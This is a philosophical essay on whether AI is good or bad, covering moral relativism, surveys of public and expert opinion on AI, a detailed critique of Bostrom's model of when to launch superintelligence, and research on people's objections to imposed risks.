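According to *speaker relativism*, which James Dreier defended in 1990, a moral claim is true or false relative to the standards of the person making it. Gilbert Harman, another relativist, compares morality to motion. A cup on a train table is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is *really* moving. Similarly, AI could be bad relative to the prioritarian's standards and good relative to the utilitarian's, and both could be right. People can still be wrong by their own standards, as a utilitarian would be if he thought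 AI was good because he had misjudged its effects.

Stephen Finlay's *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) relates "good" to an end instead. Roughly, something is good relative to an end if it makes that end more likely than it would otherwise be:

P(end, given the thing) > P(end, without the thing)

Suppose that AI raises the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040 from 20 to 50 percent and lowers the chance that everyone who wants a job can find one from 40 to 25 percent. Then AI is good relative to the cure and bad relative to full employment. Both claims are objective, and people can accept them even if they care about neither end, just as they can accept that poison is good for killing rats whether or not they want rats killed.

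Most people who call AI bad don't mention an end. Finlay argues that we leave ends out when we assume our listeners share them, as when someone in a kitchen says that a knife is no good. In a moral argument, we may leave out an end that we know the listener doesn't share, because talking as if everyone must care about it pressures them to do so. The theory is very convincing about knives, but its critics doubt that a person who says torture is bad means only that it is bad relative to some end, even an unspoken one.

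J. L. Mackie agreed with the critics about what people mean by moral claims, but concluded that people who make them are mistaken. In *Ethics* (1977), he argued that moral claims are supposed to be objectively binding on everyone, whatever their ends, and that nothing in the world makes any such claim true. This view is called an *error theory*. One of his reasons was that moral codes vary so much between societies. He thought people's ways of life explain this variation better than differences in how clearly they see a moral truth. He suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. His other reason was that objective values would be very strange, because they would have to give everyone who knew about them a reason to act, and we would need a special way of detecting them.

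If Mackie is right, the utilitarian and the prioritarian are both wrong when they claim that AI is objectively good or objectively bad. But he accepted that claims relative to a standard can be true. Judges at a sheepdog trial can be right or wrong about which dog meets the criteria, and someone can likewise be right that AI fails a prioritarian standard. Mackie denied only that anything in the world obliges us to adopt that standard.

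Realists reply that the argument from strangeness would also count against objective reasons for belief. If it is strange that suffering should give everyone a reason to act, it seems just as strange that fossils should give everyone a reason to believe in evolution, whether or not they want to believe it. Terence Cuneo develops this reply in *The Normative Web* (2007). An error theorist can give up objective reasons for belief as well, but then it is unclear why anyone ought to be persuaded by Mackie's arguments.

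### Does relativism make disagreement disappear?

The standard objection to relativism is that it implies people don't disagree when they obviously do. If Theusch says "I'm hungry" and the shop owner says "I'm not", they haven't contradicted each other. If "AI is bad" means "AI is bad by my standards", they also don't contradict each other when one says AI is bad and the other says it isn't, and it is hard to see why they are arguing. Moore raised this kind of objection in 1912 to the idea that moral claims describe the speaker's own feelings.

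Relativists usually borrow their reply from Charles Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944). Two people plan to have dinner together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. They may agree on every fact about both restaurants and still disagree, because they can't both get what they want. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. Theusch and the shop owner share roads and laws, so the country can't both ban driverless trucks and allow them. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell added in 2013 that people often use a word like "bad" to argue, without saying so, over which standard to apply.

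The reply works well for most public arguments about AI, because people have to decide together what to do, but less well when there is nothing to decide. Most of us think that a Roman who approved of slavery was wrong, not just that he wanted something we don't, and we can't be negotiating with him. Some relativists, following John MacFarlane, make truth depend on the standards of whoever is *assessing* a claim. On this view, we can correctly say that the Roman's claim was false. But the Roman, assessing our claim by his standards, could correctly call it false too, and a realist will say that this is the problem.

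### Do ordinary people think morality is objective?

Mackie and many realists think that ordinary people intend their moral claims to be objective. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested this in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008). They gave students statements about facts, morals, social conventions (such as not wearing pyjamas to a seminar) and tastes. The students classified each statement as true, false or a matter of opinion. Then, after learning that someone else disagreed with them, they chose between answers such as that the other person was mistaken or that neither of them had to be mistaken.

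On average, the students treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and more objective than conventions or tastes. But their answers varied widely between moral issues. Most thought it was simply true that shooting into a crowd is wrong, while very few thought there was a true answer about abortion. In later experiments, Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that people treated a moral belief as more objective if they thought most others shared it.

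Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that the students had been imagining someone from their own culture. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), they described a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by, and asked whether at least one person had to be wrong if a classmate and someone else disagreed about him. Agreement that one had to be wrong averaged roughly 5 on a seven-point scale when the other person was also a classmate, less when he came from an isolated warrior society, and roughly 3 when he was an alien who cared only about making more pentagons.

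Other results count against the idea that people are simply objectivists. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright worried that participants in earlier studies had misunderstood the possible answers, so in a 2020 study they explained the options more carefully. Most of the answers were not objectivist. Matthew Fisher and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people discuss controversial topics online. Those told to argue to win were more likely to say afterwards that there was one correct answer than those told to learn from each other. So whether someone thinks a disagreement about AI has one correct answer may depend on whether they are trying to win the argument or learn from it.

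These studies weaken any argument that starts from the premise that everyone takes morality to be objective. They can't show whether it is objective. Mackie thought almost everyone was wrong to believe that it is, so even a study in which every participant believed it would not have counted against his view.

### What do opinion polls about AI measure?

Pollsters usually ask whether AI is good or bad without asking what people mean by it. An exception is an October 2026 Ipsos poll, described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), in which 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good. Asked about its effect on them personally, 49 percent said bad and 50 percent said good. At least 8 percent of the sample (57 − 49) must therefore have called AI bad for society without calling it bad for themselves, so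 they can't just have been reporting their own losses. The near-tie on personal effects may depend on the wording, though, because Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more adults expected a negative than a positive impact on themselves, as well as on society.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that used random samples. Pew asked about feelings and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle option. Quinnipiac University asked about effects and found that 55 percent expected more harm than good, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. These questions differ, since a patient can be more worried than excited about an operation and still expect it to do more good than harm. Wording generally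 matters a lot, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the overall result doesn't depend on one pollster's choice of words.

Some answers vary with the purpose of the technology, as we would expect from Finlay's theory. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more Americans saw harm than good in AI's impact on education and on their daily lives, but they were divided about health care. A person can answer these three questions differently without being inconsistent.

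Other questions are about facts, even though people's politics affect their answers. ABC News reports that 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction. Estimating whether humanity will survive doesn't require a theory of value, so the two groups disagree about the evidence or about what counts as "high". The gap was wider on economic inequality, where 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of AI increasing it.

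Questions about priorities come closer to measuring people's standards. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans cared more about competing with other countries, and Democrats about limiting environmental harm.

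This difference may come from beliefs about the facts rather than from values. A Republican may give competition more weight because she thinks China is about to overtake the United States, and she might change her mind if she learned that China was years behind. To isolate moral standards, a pollster could describe the same outcome to everybody, with specific numbers of jobs lost and illnesses cured, and ask whether it was better or worse than a world without AI. If people accepted the description, any remaining disagreement would more likely be about values.

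People outside the United States tend to be more positive about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average and people in Europe and North America more nervous, though many people were both excited and nervous.

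These differences may partly reflect what AI does for different people. Across the countries Ipsos surveyed, 70 percent of high-income workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 54 percent of low-income workers. If AI helps some workers more than others, some of the disagreement about it is only apparent, because each group is right about how AI affects its own members.

### Who do experts think is most at risk?

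Experts know more than the public about some effects of AI, but they don't have the same advantage on questions of value. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, using the Delphi method. The experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's reasons, and could then revise their ratings. This approximates giving everyone the same evidence. Disagreements that fade between rounds were probably about information or definitions, although some experts may have drifted towards the majority.

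The experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly every risk, the median rating was 4 or 5 for both people who use AI and people affected by it who don't use it. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got a 2. The experts agreed most about extreme cases, reaching consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of 5 but only 14 percent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

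So the experts largely agree about who would be hurt if things went wrong. This doesn't mean AI is bad for those people on balance, because the ratings leave out benefits, and the people who use AI most may also gain the most from it. The probabilities in the study are also expert opinions, not measured frequencies. For example, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities an average 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions.

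They agreed much less about what to worry about. When each expert picked three main concerns from the full list, only 26.8 percent chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks. The disagreement might reflect different forecasts or different values. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest the experts may have been considering things the severity scale didn't measure.

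That scale already contains moral judgments. It counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which treats one death as equal to a loss of $100,000. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, and at that rate a million deaths would be as bad as losing $10 trillion. The scale also leaves out direct harm to animals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and they needed some common scale to compare such different harms.

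Asking more experts would make the forecasts more reliable, but neither they nor the whole public could show us how much money a life is worth or whether a chicken's suffering counts. A poll can show which standards people use, and widespread opposition may be a reason not to impose a technology on them. But the poll would show that the majority's standard is *correct* only if majorities decide what is correct, and then whether AI is good or bad could differ from one country to another.

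## Would superintelligence be good or bad for the people now alive?

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated who would suffer if AI went wrong, but not what those people could gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh both in the most extreme case, which is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He accepts that such a system might kill everyone, and asks whether people alive today could still expect to live longer if somebody built it.

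The analysis covers only people who already exist. This simplifies the calculation, partly by avoiding the non-identity problem, which arises because the launch date would change who is born afterwards.

### A patient who will die anyway

Bostrom thinks that writers who compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette use the wrong baseline. Someone who refuses to play goes home unharmed, but if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will still die, most of them within a few decades. About 170,000 people already die every day.

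He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works, he gains many years in better health. Whether he should have it depends on the odds, how much longer he would live if it worked, and whether a better surgeon might become available.

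The simplest version of the argument allows only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year. If that risk never rose with age, they would live for about 1,400 years on average.

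If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. At a risk of 97 percent, the average person would have a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, which averages out to 42 years, slightly more than 40. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the tolerable risk would rise to 98.6 percent.

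The arithmetic is correct, but few people would want to decide this way. Almost everyone would die at once, and the average would stay above 40 only because of a small chance of an extremely long life. Bostrom treats this model as a starting point, since we could also launch later, when the risk might be lower.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient might postpone an operation because surgeons are improving, but he could die while he waits. Bostrom turns this trade-off into a formula for the best delay:

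t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t* is the delay, in years, that gives the highest life expectancy.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, from 20 percent to 18 percent and so on, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying before the launch. For someone with 40 years left, it is 1/40, or 0.025.
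- m₁ is the yearly risk of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

The formula gives the point at which another year of waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. For the average person, waiting at first removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk per year (0.105 × 0.20). But she also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in that year, and if she dies, there is an 80 percent chance that she misses a launch that would have succeeded. Her expected loss is 2 points, or about 1.9 after allowing for the year of ordinary life she gets while waiting. Waiting is therefore slightly better at first, but stops being better after about eight months.

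Slow safety research is often a reason against a long delay. If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the average person should not wait at all, because she would probably die before the risk fell much. She should wait 2.6 years if the risk falls by 50 percent a year, and 1.3 years if it falls by 90 percent. Bostrom finds that very long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow but not useless.

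People disagree about the starting risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence are often around 5 percent. At that level, launching at once is best for the average person under the formula. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the risk above 10 percent within the next decade, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50 percent. At 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years. People who share all of Bostrom's values could therefore disagree by almost a decade about when to launch because they estimate the risk differently.

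### Three people, three launch dates

The formula uses an average person, which hides large differences between people. Bostrom doesn't calculate dates for individuals, so these three people are invented: a student with 60 years left, a teacher with 40 and a retired nurse with 9. The starting risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The table shows the results for a successful launch that leads to 1,400 years of life, and for one that adds only 20 years to each person's remaining years. The tolerable risks are for a choice between launching now and never launching.

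| | Student | Teacher | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without superintelligence | 60 | 40 | 9 |
| Yearly risk of dying | 1.7% | 2.5% | 11.1% |
| Tolerable risk, if success brings 1,400 years | 95.7% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Best delay, if success brings 1,400 years | 4 years | 8 months | None |
| Tolerable risk, if success adds 20 years | 25% | 33% | 69% |
| Best delay, if success adds 20 years | 17 years | 11 years | None |

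Waiting is worse for the nurse, because each year of delay carries an 11 percent chance that she dies before the launch. With these figures, anyone with less than about 37 years left to live should want superintelligence immediately.

The three people can't each have the launch date they prefer, because a launch that kills everyone kills the student along with the nurse. If success brings 1,400 years of life, launching today gives each of them an expected 1,120 years. Waiting four years would raise the student's figure by about 22 years and lower the nurse's by about 340, so adding up life-years would favor the nurse's preference. The teacher gains less than one year from her eight-month delay, so its exact length hardly matters to her.

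However, the formula assumes that the student has a constant 1.7 percent risk of dying each year, whereas a healthy young adult's real risk is below 0.1 percent and rises much later. She loses almost nothing by waiting while her risk stays as low as the one superintelligence is supposed to offer. With ordinary death rates, the same reasoning would probably have her wait two decades or more. A constant risk is a reasonable simplification for an average over the whole population, but it greatly overstates how impatient the young should be.

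Illness and poverty matter as well as age. Bostrom points out that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. A 30-year-old with terminal cancer has more in common with the nurse than with the student. He also warns that if the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may find its own reasons to put it off.

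### Impatience, caution and testing

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now, but many people care less about the distant future. When Bostrom discounts each future year by 3 percent and keeps the starting risk and rate of progress the same, the best delay for the average person rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between now and never. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the tolerable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. That is still very high, but the original figure doesn't warrant much confidence if a modest discount rate can more than halve it.

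Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon. With a 3 percent discount rate and life after launch twice as good as life now, the best delay goes back to zero.

People are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom accounts for this caution by raising a person's total years to the power of 0.74, a figure based on studies of how people value length of life. This resembles the square-root rule for the self-driving vans, but it applies to one person's years instead of comparing different people. By this measure, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, not 35 times. When he adds this adjustment to the version with discounting and a better life,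 the best delay rises from zero to about 13 months, and the risk at launch is still almost 18 percent.

The steady 10 percent fall in risk is unrealistic too. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once one exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects progress to be fast at that point and then slow down. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause lasts about 16 months and roughly halves it.

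This is the basis for his motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence and then pause before putting it into wide use. In a scenario where such a system is five years away, he finds it would be best to skip those years if possible and pause afterwards. His reasons for expecting the burst are plausible, but he chose the rates himself, without measurements. If the real system turned out to be as hard to study as its predecessors, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it.

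Bostrom also models safety tests. Researchers begin by treating seven levels of risk as equally likely: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. The average is therefore 50 percent. Each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, they run a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average has fallen to 40 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, passing lowers the average to about 24 percent and failing raises it to about 64 percent.

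Such a test is crude, because a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. It still helps, because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortened the wait by two years and slightly raised the risk. This assumes that the developers would delay a system that failed.

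### Should the worse-off come first?

Bostrom argues that prioritarians should usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and many of them would not live to see a safer one. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The argument depends on what makes someone worse off. The nurse has priority if it is having few years left, while the student has priority if it is having lived only a short time so far. Bostrom rejects time lived so far as the measure, using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition. Both will die at 30, but there is a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It is hard to believe that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it just because he has lived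 fewer years.

Another possibility is that about seventy years make a full life and that further years add little. Bostrom compares such a life to a cup that can't hold any more. On this view, the nurse has little to gain from extra years, while the student could lose half a century, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom suspects the idea seems attractive because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health.

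These are good reasons to doubt that life stops being valuable at seventy. But a more serious problem with the prioritarian argument is that the poor might not get the treatment. The model gives everyone 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. If instead half of the world's people got 1,400 years and the other half got no extra years, the average would be 720 years and the tolerable risk would still be about 94 percent. For the half who got no extra years, the tolerable risk would be zero, because they would face the same chance of being killed with no prospect of a longer life. A prioritarian who knew that this half were mostly the world's poor would oppose the launch.

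### If future generations count

Bostrom reached very different conclusions in his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considered how many people could live if humanity spread through space. From an impersonal point of view, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. Every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

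Replacing a person with humanity in the formula illustrates the contrast. Bostrom doesn't make this calculation, and the figures are assumptions. Suppose that war, disease and other dangers give humanity a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that a successful superintelligence would lower this to 0.01 percent. If launching it carries the same starting risk of 20 percent, and that risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about 30 years, by which time the launch risk is below 1 percent.

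If people kept dying at today's rate, about 1.9 billion would die during a 30-year delay. Launching superintelligence today would have a 20 percent chance of killing about 8 billion people, or 1.6 billion on average. For someone who cares only about the people now alive, these losses are of similar size, and a successful launch could save many of the 1.9 billion. For someone who also cares about future generations, the losses aren't comparable, because humanity would survive 30 years of ordinary deaths but not a launch that killed everyone.

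The best delay of 30 years depends heavily on the assumed dangers. If humanity faced a 1 percent chance of extinction each year from other causes, the best delay would be only about eight years. And if safety research were making no progress, an impersonal view would give no reason to wait for it.

### What people want besides more years

In the long online argument over *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

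In the paper, Bostrom thinks that wishes based on love for one's family roughly cancel out, because the nurse might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while the student might accept an earlier one for her grandparents' sake. He adds in his reply to Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He says the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had planned and then set aside.

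This leaves a serious gap, because the teacher is an existing person who wants humanity to survive, and a theory about the interests of existing people has some reason to count that wish. The wish needn't be very strong to change the result. If she would give up a tenth of her own life expectancy to make human extinction less likely, she could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from nearly 19 percent to about 6 percent.

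Bostrom also told Kulveit that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people. He suggested that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories each get some weight. Another participant thought even this gave the view too much weight, and said it shouldn't guide a society's decisions. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, the participant argued, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on services for people today than on storing nuclear waste safely.

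He is probably right about government spending. But caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any. The critic pointed out that almost any politician would think it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people would accept the gamble even for themselves. He expects that the average person would not take even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and that most people would think the question was crazy. He has no survey to support this, and people often change their minds about strange offers once they understand them. But, as he says, it would be paternalistic to launch superintelligence on the assumption that they would change their minds, and a mistake would kill everyone.

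He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, though this objection is more about who may impose such a risk than whether it is a good bet. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that a patient makes the final decision about an operation, but an analysis of the odds can still help him decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but may get superintelligence even if he refuses it.

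### Would we kill 97 people to save three?

Another objection arose from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Out of eight billion people, 240 million would survive. Most of us would consider it monstrous to kill the rest so that the survivors could have long lives.

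The certain death of 97 percent of people seems better in one respect, because the survivors could have children and humanity would go on. So if we refuse that bargain, it is hard to see why we should accept a gamble that is equally bad for existing people and worse for future generations. The objection also applies at lower risks. In the simpler models, a launch with an 18 percent chance of killing everyone would be equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for certain.

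Bostrom has answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. He also says that some people object when a few end up with centuries of life and the rest with none, even if everybody had the same chance beforehand.

Both points are reasonable, and a believer in rights or equality could accept them. But they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out. If these considerations rule out killing 1.5 billion people for certain, even when that raises life expectancy, they might also rule out the gamble, and more careful calculations of life expectancy can't tell us whether they do. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also weaker for the developer who launches the system than for a government that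 fails to stop it.

### How much depends on living to 1,400?

If success brought a million years of life instead of 1,400, the teacher's best delay would fall only from eight months to about five. A shorter life expectancy would change the answer more. If she could expect 100 years after a successful launch, she should wait about five years, and if she could expect only 20 years more than she has now, she should wait 11. If the choice were between launching now and never, those 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33 percent, compared with 97 percent for 1,400 years.

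Whether superintelligence would cure ageing is therefore a central question, and nobody knows the answer. Bostrom gives reasons for optimism about medicine but no probability that the cure would work. In his defence, even a small chance of living 1,400 years greatly raises the average lifespan. If success had only a 10 percent chance of bringing those years and otherwise changed nothing, the tolerable risk would still be 77 percent. People who distrust this conclusion might reasonably object to relying on averages, since even if superintelligence succeeded, there would be a 90 percent chance that they had taken an enormous risk for nothing.

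Medicine might also make progress without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would be a reason to wait. He thinks that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people now alive would still be there to benefit. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, even though weaker AI systems might help bring it about.

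Finally, the models treat death as the worst outcome. Bostrom observes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable risk of building one could be even higher than that of extinction. But survival under such a system, or under a dictator who controlled it, might be worse than death. Someone who thinks this likely should subtract the years lived this way from the total instead of adding them.

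### Nobody sets the date

The formula treats the launch date as one person's choice. Bostrom says that nobody has this much control, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Even if a one-year pause would be ideal, trying to bring one about might make things worse. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and the people waiting for treatment would never get it.

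Häggström worries that policymakers will ignore these qualifications. He compares them to a deniability clause, because Bostrom published the analysis that favours speed and postponed the one that would probably favour caution. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that people might quote the paper carelessly. Possible misuse doesn't make the paper wrong, but Bostrom writes in the abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and a hurried reader could easily miss that this is true only from one moral point of view.

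Bostrom looks most favourably on a pause in which the leading developer delays its own launch and uses its lead over competitors to make the system safer. This needs no new laws or treaties and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He estimates that any such lead is now a few months, so even the teacher's eight-month delay might be longer than one company could manage alone.

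## Is a technology worse when the people it affects have no control over it?

Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, most people will have no chance to refuse if somebody launches a superintelligence. Many people think a technology is worse when the people it endangers have no say in it. We can test this view by comparing two technologies that differ only in whether those people have a say.

Suppose a million people ride electric scooters they bought themselves, and ten of them die in accidents each year. Another million people live around a power station whose fumes also kill ten of them a year. Everyone in both groups has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from these causes each year, but only the riders chose the risk. Most of us would find the power station more objectionable.

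One reason is that people who can choose will usually turn down risks that aren't worth it to them. Suppose every resident would pay $50 a year to avoid the fumes, and the station's cheap electricity is worth $100 a year to half of them and $10 to the other half. If they could choose, the first half would accept the risk and be $50 better off, and the other half would decline it. Because nobody can decline, the second half are $40 worse off. Imposed technologies therefore tend to be bad for more people, because they also reach people who would have turned them down.

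But suppose the electricity is worth $100 to every resident, and a scooter is worth the same to every rider. If the power station still seems worse, one possible explanation is that having no control is itself bad for the residents. Another is that exposing people to a risk without asking wrongs them, whether or not it makes their lives worse. A third is that we simply feel more strongly about imposed risks than chosen ones. The station's owner could address a mere feeling by reassuring people, but would have to do more if it was wronging them.

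### How strongly do people object to imposed risks?

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much risk people accept by looking at the risks they already lived with. He estimated the deaths and benefits from various activities and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. From the gap between the curves, he suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

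Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined Starr's data and found little support for this number. Starr had drawn the involuntary curve from four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a person, but another reasonable method gave only about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to his figures, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between the two kinds of risk. They still thought personal control plays an important part in whether people accept a risk.

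Starr's method also assumes that if people put up with something, they find it acceptable. But a family may live beside a power station only because it can't afford to move.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Participants scored each one on nine scales, such as how voluntary its risks were and how much people dreaded them. Dread went with higher perceived risk, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk was only 0.08.

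Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. The new participants ranked the risks in much the same order, but this time involuntariness did matter. With the other eight characteristics held constant, each step towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale added about 10 points to perceived risk, where average scores ran from 17 to 77. Each step towards "controllable" added nearly 15 points, though we would expect it to lower perceived risk if people feared what they couldn't control. These estimates can shift easily because there were only 30 activities and the nine characteristics overlap. They also measure only how risky an activity seems, and someone can think an imposed risk is small and still object to it.

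Self-driving cars allow a more direct test. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked about 1,050 people in China and South Korea how acceptable they found various accident rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Half judged the rates for human drivers and half for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of each group would accept and found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

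Giving up the steering wheel is probably not the only reason people want this extra safety. In two further experiments, students imagined riding as passengers, either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car that was just as safe. They found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, even though they would have had no control in either case. Their lower trust in the machine explained the difference better than fear did.

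People also want to keep control of the car partly because they overestimate how safely they drive. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 1,745 Americans. The typical respondent thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. The safer people thought they were, the more safety they demanded from self-driving cars. In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants that most drivers overrate themselves. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile for safety on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. Those who were told also demanded less safety from human taxi drivers, but not detectably less from self-driving cars.

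People object more to some risks they can't control, but it is hard to separate the effect of control from the effects of trust, familiarity and dread. Even a study that separated them wouldn't show that the objection is only a feeling. Most people mind having $20 stolen more than losing it, even though they know the amount is the same.

### Is it bad for someone to be at risk if nothing happens?

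Philosophers study this question using "pure" risks, which are risks that never turn into harm. In the usual example, a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping friend and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the friend never finds out. Almost everyone thinks the man did something terrible, but it is less clear that anything bad happened to his friend.

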